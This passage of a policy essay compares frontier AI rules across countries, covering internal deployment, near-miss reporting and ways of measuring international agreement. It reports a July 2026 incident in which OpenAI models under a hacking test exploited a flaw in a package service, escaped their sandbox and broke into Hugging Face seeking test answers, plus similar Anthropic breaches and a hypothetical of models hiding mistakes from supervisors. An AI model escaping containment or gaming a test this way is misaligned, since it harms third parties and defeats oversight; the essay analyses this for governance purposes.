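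This evidence does not show that these countries indirectly regulate frontier developers. The UAE and Chile have no reporting provisions. Japan's two reporting provisions cover a public body and its suppliers, so a developer that sells directly to a ministry might have to report incidents to it, but only as a supplier.

### Duties that come from Brussels

Neither France nor Germany has a binding national law aimed at general-purpose AI or a national requirement to report incidents. But the EU's AI Act, including its reporting duty, applies directly in both countries without any national act.

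A search of French statutes would therefore find no reporting duty, and leaving that cell of the table empty might suggest that France is content to leave developers alone. Filling it with EU law would wrongly suggest that the French parliament had written such a duty. French ministers did help adopt the EU AI Act, but that doesn't show what parliament would have done by itself. Schwab and colleagues handle this sensibly by giving each EU country two rows, one for national law and one for EU law. A developer needs the EU row, and someone studying French politics needs both. Switzerland, which relies on the Act from outside the EU, has only a national row.

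### Models that never leave the company

A researcher can call a question unaddressed only after searching for official discussion of it, such as a bill, a consultation or a defined term, and finding none. Four questions about frontier AI look like good candidates, and the first concerns models that a developer uses only inside its own company.

Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and far more access, sometimes including permission to start training runs. The study compared three frontier laws and a federal bill from 2025, as they stood in January 2026:

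| Law or bill | What applies to internal use | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service "for own use" | How far the duties on models apply if the company never sells the model |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess the risks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter | When internal use becomes "extensive" enough to require a review |
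| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, and large developers must also register | The same, and the act covers only models with a link to New York |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Developers must hand over code and model weights on request | How officials would learn that an internal model exists |

The three gaps Kwon and Casper identify include the rules' ambiguous scope, shown in the table, and regulators' inability to see internal models. Unlike public models, internal models have no outside users to complain about them. Regulators can demand documents only if they know a company has a model covered by the law, but they often need the documents to find that out.

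The other gap is that companies assess models at fixed points while internal models change all the time. California and New York let the developer decide which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure. If a company makes forty changes that each improve a model's performance by 1 percent, the model ends up about 49 percent better, and the company could call every change minor.

These are real weaknesses, but internal use is not an unaddressed gap in the United States. Legislators in California and New York wrote "internal use" into their acts, and the FRONTIER Act covers it too. They left open when internal use becomes "extensive". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the EU position as an open question, so Europeans still have to settle whether the AI Act is silent on internal use before anyone can ask why.

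Countries without a frontier developer unsurprisingly have no rule on internal use, since they have no company whose internal models they could inspect. Until July 2026, a minister in Kenya or Peru could reasonably have thought that a model used only inside a San Francisco company was a matter for California.

### Reporting a near miss

None of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a binding duty to report near misses. Two non-binding documents come close. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but developers usually report one to the AI Office only if they themselves conclude that it has materially undermined their case that the model is safe. Korea's financial guidelines cover incidents that "may occur", without requiring such a judgment first.

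Other fields treat near misses as valuable information. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the smallpox approach to a few AI events, such as the theft of model weights. They argue for reporting before anyone is harmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but never learn what the thief did with it.

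Lawmakers have considered near-miss reporting in California, where legislators drafted a broader duty and then narrowed it, and in Britain, where a parliamentary committee has called its absence a weakness. The EU code's drafters clearly considered it too. Elsewhere, the omission may come from a borrowed definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most official definitions of an AI incident, including the OECD's, require harm to have occurred. A ministry that copies the OECD's definition leaves out near misses, perhaps without any official having discussed them.

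The excuse that a government overlooked a missing rule is getting weaker. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades arrangements for overseeing frontier AI, has a separate criterion for whether incident reporting covers near misses, and a government with a low mark can read the reasons for it.

### Patterns that no single company can see

Suppose that in one year, five developers each notice three cases of a model hiding its mistakes from its supervisors. Each company investigates only after ten cases, so none of them investigates. The industry has had fifteen cases in total, but nobody has added them up.

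Every reporting duty in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls. No rule creates a body to combine reports from several developers. The closest is guidance directing one supervisor to understand the models its licensees build and use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports. Even in the EU, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the largest models go to the AI Office, with no mandate to consolidate them.

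Some harms also have no single incident to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no individual conversation would meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, by looking for an unusual rise in the rate of losses rather than at any one loss. Under that approach, a rise from 0.07 to 0.12 percent in a month would be the event to report.

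The best candidate for a question that nobody has addressed is whether some body should look for the same failure across companies, though two laws touch on related matters. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions harm that spreads "at scale across the value chain". SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to publish combined figures each year from 2027, but only on incidents serious enough to meet its narrow definition. Neither shows that a legislature considered creating such a body and decided against it.

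### Bans that start at a measured capability

A law could ban any model whose dangerous abilities exceed a set threshold, such as helping untrained people complete more than a given share of the steps needed to make a nerve agent. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target something a system can do and 13 target a harmful result. None sets a capability threshold.

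Existing rules on loss of control differ widely. Emirati ethics documents reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches, India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions, and developers that sign the EU code agree not to proceed in some circumstances. A company couldn't use one test to check whether it complied with all four.

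Most of the discussion has taken place outside government. In September 2025, campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable bans by the end of 2026. Officials have considered bans and ways to measure AI capabilities separately. Britain's government refused to back a bill to ban superintelligence, which the bill defined by what a system can do to the authorities, without including a test. In the United States, the June order on pre-release testing gave three agencies sixty days to produce a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models are powerful enough to cover, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. Models that meet that threshold would be subject to a voluntary review, not a ban.

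This kind of ban is also missing for a practical reason. Most of the testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues found don't specify what counts as failing. Even a government that wants a ban can't write one until it can state a failing score and trust the test that produces it. I would call the absence reluctant inaction in the countries that have thought about it and a gap in the rest.

### What changed in July 2026

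On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that could reach the outside only through a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

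California's frontier law didn't require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped their sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the incident fell outside the state's narrow definition and that the law also excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows a need for better requirements to share information.

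Anthropic had a similar problem. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests, and it found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, according to Mondaq. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the models with internet access. Anthropic found these incidents only after OpenAI had made its own public, which is a good argument for a body that compares reports across developers.

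After 21 July, a government with an AI ministry could hardly claim not to know that models can escape from tests. Britain had even less excuse, because its AI Security Institute had similar incidents during its own tests and disclosed them in its *Incident Report*.

But as the milk case *Zuber* showed, awareness has to concern the specific question. Every government learned about containment, internal testing and near misses from the July incidents, but much less about capability thresholds. A government may also know about a problem before it has had a chance to act, so a parliament that spent August in recess deserves some allowance, though much less by December.

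The responses so far are uneven:

- In the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, developers of the costliest models would have to be able to shut them down and report incidents within 15 days, and defying a federal shutdown order could cost $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act arrived on the same day, but its drafts predate the incident.
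- In the US Senate, negotiators began drafting a duty of care for frontier developers in September.
- The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but is not publishing it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Outsiders can't tell whether it deals with containment.
- Britain's government rejected kill-switch powers for ministers and a ban on superintelligence. It now wants other countries to agree on guardrails that include quick incident reporting.
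- In the EU, politicians are still arguing about whether the AI Act already reaches the testing phase.

Most of these proposals would not have prevented the July breach. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* complains that none of the remedies proposed in September covered the design of test environments or the rules for running dangerous tests. This criticism seems fair for the Senate draft. A kill switch helps only if the company knows that its model has escaped, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues more broadly that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. If so, even countries that pass many AI laws might lack a narrow rule on test environments.

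Schwab and colleagues ended their search nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, so their blank entries can't show how anyone responded to it. For most of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, the right entry on containment is "coverage uncertain", the study's label for an unfinished search.

### Does general law leave any real gaps?

Some lawyers would say the search for gaps is misconceived, because every country has law on negligence, crime and unsafe products, and none of it has an exception for AI. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* lists agency, contract, criminal, tort, property and insurance law among the fields that will shape how people manage the effects of AI agents. Developers are subject to all of these even where the legislature has passed no AI act.

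The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach supports this view, because states did not need a frontier AI statute to act. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* lists state actions beginning on 3 August, when fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama and then California issued subpoenas. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

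But general law fits these cases badly in places. Hacking is usually a crime only if somebody intends it. OpenAI told its models to hack a test target but did not tell them to leave the test and attack another company, and CSET expects disputes over what "state of mind" means for an AI agent. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, and a court may look to industry practice. If several developers were running similar tests with similar precautions, that practice might excuse the conduct that worries people. Product safety rules mostly apply to things already on the market, not to unreleased models.

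These difficulties might shrink as courts decide cases. The larger problem is that general law mostly determines who pays after something goes wrong, and rarely requires a developer to report near misses to the government. A government that relies on negligence law has a reasonable answer to whether a developer can be liable for a model that escapes, but negligence law doesn't address whether the developer must report the escape.

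Liability can make reporting less likely. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), worries that companies will hide problems if they expect to be punished for disclosing them. He is warning about new regulation, but the concern also applies to lawsuits under older law. This is a reason to pair liability with a duty to report, and perhaps to treat companies that report promptly more leniently.

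The state investigations also started with a voluntary disclosure. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures as of July, though others may have had failures they didn't disclose. Hugging Face may well have had a negligence claim before OpenAI came forward, but it had no way of knowing whom to sue.

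## Does the number of rules show how far countries agree?

The number of countries with frontier AI rules can be a misleading measure of how far the world agrees on a norm. A country with no such rule may still have negligence law that makes a developer pay for the damage an escaped model does, or a minister who endorsed incident reporting at a summit. Another country may publish a dozen AI documents that impose no obligations. People often use the number anyway, mainly because it is the easiest figure to get.

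### One norm in six countries

Six invented countries differ in how they treat the norm that developers should report serious incidents to the government. Tessaly and Corvia have AI statutes that require the reports. Denmoor's digital ministry has published three guidance papers recommending them. Pell has no text on AI, because its financial supervisor already makes banks report serious system failures and the government thinks that is enough. Quillon's foreign minister endorsed incident reporting in an international declaration, but the government has done nothing about it since. Norland's parliament voted the idea down.

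| Country | Binding AI rule | Any AI text of its own | Accepts the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessaly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corvia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denmoor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pell | No | No | Yes |
| Quillon | No | No | Yes |
| Norland | No | No | No |
| Agreement | 33% | 50% | 83% |

All three percentages are correct, and a newspaper could honestly report either that only a third of countries have acted or that five out of six agree. Counting documents would be a worse measure than any of these percentages. Denmoor has three of the five documents, so it would look like the most committed country, even though no company there has to report anything.

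The 83 percent figure depends on a judgement about Pell and Quillon, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the true figure and the other two as errors. Pell's government accepts that somebody should report serious AI failures, but it has asked only banks to do so. A strict reader would say that it hasn't accepted a norm about developers. Quillon's minister may have signed the declaration out of politeness to the host. Without those two countries, acceptance falls to 50 percent. The figure for binding rules requires much less judgement, which is a legitimate reason to use it.

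### Fifteen countries, sixteen, or one

Schwab and colleagues summarise their findings as jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". In their abstract, they report that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas they searched, but in their conclusion they put the number at fifteen.

The count from the study's summary table is fifteen if each country gets credit only for its own texts, because Germany has provisions of its own in just two areas. It is sixteen if Germany also gets credit for EU law. In the same sentence, the conclusion gives eleven as the number of jurisdictions that cover all four areas, which is true only if France and Germany get credit for EU law, so sixteen would have been the consistent figure. Alternatively, the researchers may have left out Taiwan's disputed provision on evaluation, which would bring sixteen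 back down to fifteen.

One country more or less hardly matters. The choice of test matters a great deal, as these counts from the same study show:

| What a jurisdiction needs in order to count | Its own rules only | Crediting France and Germany with EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A provision, even in a draft bill, in at least three areas | 15 | 16 |
| A provision in all four areas | 9 | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 | 7 |
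| At least one binding provision | 10 | 12 |
| Binding rules about AI in general in all four areas | 1 | 3 |

Agreement in this study can be calculated as either 80 percent or 5 percent without an arithmetic error. The higher figure includes Chile, whose provisions are all in a bill that its Congress has not passed.

Eighty-five provisions, or 22 percent, are binding. The EU has 26 and Brazil 18, together 52 percent of the binding provisions. The EU and Brazil regulate different people, though. Some of the EU's provisions apply to the companies that build models. Brazil's come from criminal, judicial and electoral instruments, including one on how courts use AI and another on synthetic material in election campaigns. The UK is third with twelve, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The total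 of binding provisions therefore counts duties on companies such as OpenAI together with duties on Brazilian courts.

The totals also depend on drafting style. Because one record normally covers one section, a legislature that splits a duty across four short sections gets a higher total than one that writes a single long section. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, while eight of South Korea's 16 are.

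Countries that address the same subject may not want the same thing done about it. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI, but fewer than a quarter of those provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Under most of them, a developer that found a serious danger could comply by recording it in its own files.

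### Two thresholds and a copied bill

The EU and South Korea look like the closest match in the sample because only they use the amount of training computation to help decide which models face heavier duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, but a developer may try to rebut this, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and is only one of three conditions a model must meet. The other two concern whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are.

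So the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has heavier duties in Europe but not in Korea. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those estimates, the EU's threshold covered about eighteen models and Korea's at most three. A table that recorded only whether each jurisdiction uses a compute threshold would not show this difference.

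Similar wording can also come from copying. One Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised AI bill follows the EU AI Act closely, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either. Software that compares legal texts would place Chile near the EU, even though hardly anyone in Chile with a say over the bill seems to want it.

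Countries that borrow from the EU have mostly not borrowed its rules for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions other than Korea had adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use AI for. None had adopted its category for general-purpose models by name.

### Nine texts on frontier AI

CSIS found more agreement than Schwab and colleagues did. It compared nine texts: six state bills (California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that twenty companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic.

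Four measures appear in all nine texts. Developers have to write a framework explaining how they will manage severe risks, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks they find. Every text except Anthropic's also asks for security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. CSIS describes the four measures as an emerging global baseline.

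The texts differ much more in whom they regulate and which harms they cover. SB 1047 put duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. All the American bills cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU's code also covers harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation.

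The texts also set very different thresholds for a catastrophe or a serious incident. Suppose a patient dies after following a chatbot's bad advice about a drug. The EU's code gives a developer ten days to report a death that its model caused. Under SB 53, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and one death is far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. A table would still list both as requiring incident reports.

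The nine texts are also somewhat weaker evidence of a global baseline than their number suggests, because they don't come from nine governments. Companies wrote or negotiated two of them. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had passed its bill when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. The remaining four come from three American states and the EU, whose code is voluntary, although it spells out duties that the AI Act makes compulsory.

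The people behind the texts also overlap. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Mostly the same companies lobbied on all of the texts. CSIS concludes that the frameworks evolved together rather than the EU simply exporting its own. The agreement is real, but it is a weaker guide to what other governments would accept than if four groups had written the texts independently. CSIS acknowledges that voices from the Global South are conspicuously absent.

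The state laws may also resemble each other for a simpler reason. CSIS suggests that California's final text "locked in" a version that could pass, and that New York and Massachusetts then moved towards it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed that ban. The similarity between the California and New York laws may reflect what companies would tolerate more than what legislators in either state wanted.

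### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

CSIS included only texts about frontier AI safety, while Schwab and colleagues selected by place and left out the two countries where companies build frontier models. These choices largely determine how much agreement each study can find.

Suppose that four of twenty countries have a frontier AI statute and all four statutes require a safety framework. Agreement on safety frameworks is 100 percent among statutes but 20 percent among countries. Now one of the other sixteen countries passes a frontier statute that requires incident reports but no safety framework. Agreement drops to 80 percent among statutes and stays at 20 percent among countries, even though one more country now regulates frontier developers.

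The results also depend on the framework used to compare countries. Schwab and colleagues based their four areas and definitions partly on the EU AI Act, the OECD and the G7, which they acknowledge helps to explain why the EU covers the framework most completely. They also note that much of the AI policy in their sample aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through skills, computing power and support for local languages. For many governments, they add, this is the more pressing half of the subject. A study that measured those policies might find a good deal of agreement among countries that appear to have no rules under this framework.

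Both studies found that governments use similar headings for what they want done about AI, but differ about who has to do it and for which models. Either study is fair evidence that legislators have settled on a common vocabulary, but not that most countries want the duties in SB 53.

### Norms that countries hold without legislating

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the few things the two governments have agreed on about AI, and a tally of AI laws would probably miss it. Governments own the weapons, so they can follow the norm by instructing their own officers, without a statute to regulate companies. Schwab and colleagues also left defence out of their search.

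The agreement involved only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, and it gave neither side a way to check on the other. It also did not define control. An officer who has four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has some control, but perhaps not the kind most people have in mind.

Biological and chemical weapons are an even clearer case. Nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban them, yet only one of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the relevant AI rules may be in security law that the study excluded. The low count accurately reflects that governments have not agreed on what a model's developer must do to keep people from making biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't measure their agreement about the weapons themselves.

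The twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample also have less reason to legislate, because none is home to a frontier developer. Sixteen of them belong to the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, a group of governments that support the G7's work on advanced AI. In 2023 the process produced a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers to work towards reporting incidents. Only ten of the twenty have a reporting provision of their own. If every member of the group accepted the whole code, agreement on incident reporting would be 80 percent rather than 50. Eighty percent is too high, since a government may join because it likes the process in general, but 50 percent is probably too low.

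Some governments may also expect foreign rules to make their own unnecessary. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether the EU's rules will shape what developers do elsewhere. One side argues that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it everywhere. The other side replies that a company can sell the same model everywhere and send the full paperwork only to Europe. For safety testing, the first argument seems reasonable. But incident reports are paperwork that a company could easily send only to Brussels, so a government that wants them will probably have to ask for them itself.

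The count can leave out even a binding treaty. Eight jurisdictions in the sample negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but Schwab and colleagues found that it covers AI in general and contains nothing specific to general-purpose models, so it added no provisions to the dataset. Leaving it out was right for a study of general-purpose AI, but it means the count misses any agreement on AI and human rights that those governments reached through the treaty.

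### What a signature shows

Governments have endorsed many statements about AI that they have not made into law. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, lists several. In Seoul in 2024, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk levels that frontier systems must not cross without effective safeguards. The article acknowledges that such efforts are often voluntary and lack clear definitions and enforcement.

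A signed declaration may not show agreement, because a government can gain publicity and goodwill by signing it and lose nothing by ignoring it. In 2021, 193 countries, including China, adopted a UNESCO recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China's police still run one of the largest camera networks in the world.

The two most recent AI summits show that a rising number of signatures can mean little. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the US and the UK refused. A year later in New Delhi, the US, the UK, China and Russia all signed, according to ThePrint (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the total as 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on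 AI Impact* (2026) reports that three more countries joined within days.

Measured by signatures, agreement among governments grew by almost half in a year. But the New Delhi text contained only voluntary initiatives, so it did not commit anyone to incident reporting. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a nonbinding agreement about inclusive, human-centred AI. The same American administration refused the earlier text and accepted the New Delhi one, most likely because it contained less of what the administration disliked, not because the administration had changed its mind about regulation.

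Countries may also refuse to sign a declaration for different reasons, as the US and UK seem to have done in Paris. Vice President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. If the British explanation was sincere, the US thought the declaration leaned too far towards regulation and the UK thought it too thin on security, but a count of refusals would treat their objections as the same.

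Still, the American refusal to sign in Paris shows that signing has some drawback for a government. As a rough illustration, suppose that governments which accept incident reporting sign a declaration endorsing it 95 percent of the time, and that governments which don't accept it sign 80 percent of the time to please the host. If a government initially has a 50 percent chance of accepting the norm, its signature raises that probability to only 54 percent, while a refusal lowers it to 20 percent. Signing is therefore poor evidence of support, and refusing is fairly good evidence of opposition, provided the declaration covers only one issue.

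### What the Manchester Compact could show

The proposed Manchester Compact is unsigned and still a year away. 10 Downing Street published four guardrails for it on 30 November 2026. Burnham wants governments to agree to incident reporting and independent checks, to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the compact before acting.

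So far this is evidence only about Britain, not the other G20 members. Britain would be a "no" under binding rules in the six-country table, but its prime minister is asking everyone else to accept the norm.

The US matters most among G20 members because it has most of the developers, and its position is discouraging. The Associated Press quotes a social media post from September in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. While the US held the G20 presidency in 2026, the group issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), whose opening paragraph is about productivity, factories and small businesses. If the Manchester text follows in 2027, the G20 will have two compacts on AI, which anyone counting documents could mistake for growing agreement on safety.

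The G20 works by consensus, so the members least willing to accept a duty have the most influence over its wording. The final text is worth comparing with Burnham's guardrails. A sentence that commits governments to making developers report serious incidents to a named authority within a fixed number of days would be strong evidence of agreement, even if it had no legal force. A sentence welcoming "transparency" would be almost no evidence of agreement, even if every member accepted it.

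### Votes, ratifications and compliance

A recorded vote is better evidence of agreement than a joint declaration, because it forces opponents to identify themselves. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. A joint declaration would have listed only the supporters. But a vote for talks commits a government to little. A vote in a national parliament for a bill that will bind companies at home is much better evidence, since members have to answer to the people who will bear the cost.

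Ratifying a treaty takes still more work, because a government often has to change its own law first. Switzerland's ministries had almost two years just to draft the legislation for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention. Ratifying is therefore stronger evidence than failing to ratify, whereas the reverse holds for declarations. Suppose that 40 percent of governments that accept a norm ratify a treaty containing it within five years, and that 5 percent of the others do. If the probability of acceptance again starts at 50 percent, ratification raises it to 89 percent, while failure to ratify within five years lowers it only to 39 percent. Anyone who counts ratifications soon after a treaty opens will find little sign of agreement, because most supporters will not have ratified yet.

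The best evidence of agreement is what people do after they agree. The Seoul commitments are one test, although they apply to companies rather than governments. CSIS cites a tracker that graded Anthropic B− for keeping them and every other leading developer C or worse. A separate index in 2025 found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism, even though those companies had almost settled on paper how to manage frontier risks.

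The signatories at Seoul pledged to withhold models with unacceptable risks, and Anthropic made a visible sacrifice consistent with that pledge when it held back Mythos. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic accepts the norm, but weak evidence about anyone else.

Nobody has comparable evidence on incident reporting yet. Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not observe whether companies send the reports or authorities act on them. The first combined figures from California are due in 2027. If they show no reports, that could mean that no incident was serious enough to count or that companies did not report the ones that were, so even compliance data will need a second source, such as news coverage or whistleblowers.

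### Which measure suits which purpose

People who need to know how far countries agree usually have a decision to make, and which countries and rules they should count depends on that decision.

| Who is asking | What to count | Result in the six-country example |
|---|---|---|
| A developer working out its legal duties | Binding rules that apply to it, including foreign ones | Tessaly and Corvia |
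| A regulator looking for partners to exchange reports with | Channels that already receive reports, under any law | Tessaly, Corvia and, for banks, Pell |
| A diplomat drafting a treaty | Acceptance, with the reasons for each refusal | Everyone but Norland, with doubts about Pell and Quillon |
| A researcher following what ministries work on | Texts of every kind | Tessaly, Corvia and Denmoor |

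International courts apply a stricter test than any of these. Denmoor's guidance papers and Quillon's declaration would not by themselves prove that either country feels legally bound.

A fifth person might ask whether anyone in government would hear about it if a frontier model caused a disaster. To answer that, it is better to count the developers that must report than the countries that have a rule. Suppose ten companies can train frontier models and nine of them are in Tessaly, which requires developers to report. Then 90 percent of developers must report, although only a third of the countries have a binding rule. The real situation is somewhat similar. Few jurisdictions have a binding reporting duty in force, but California's and the EU's apply to large American developers that offer their models there, so a few laws cover a large share of frontier developers.

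But suppose the nine companies are in Norland and sell nothing in Tessaly or Corvia. Five of the six countries would still accept the norm, or 83 percent, but nine of the ten developers would have no duty to report anything. A treaty among the other five countries would do little to change that, and the diplomat would do better to find out why Norland's parliament voted no.
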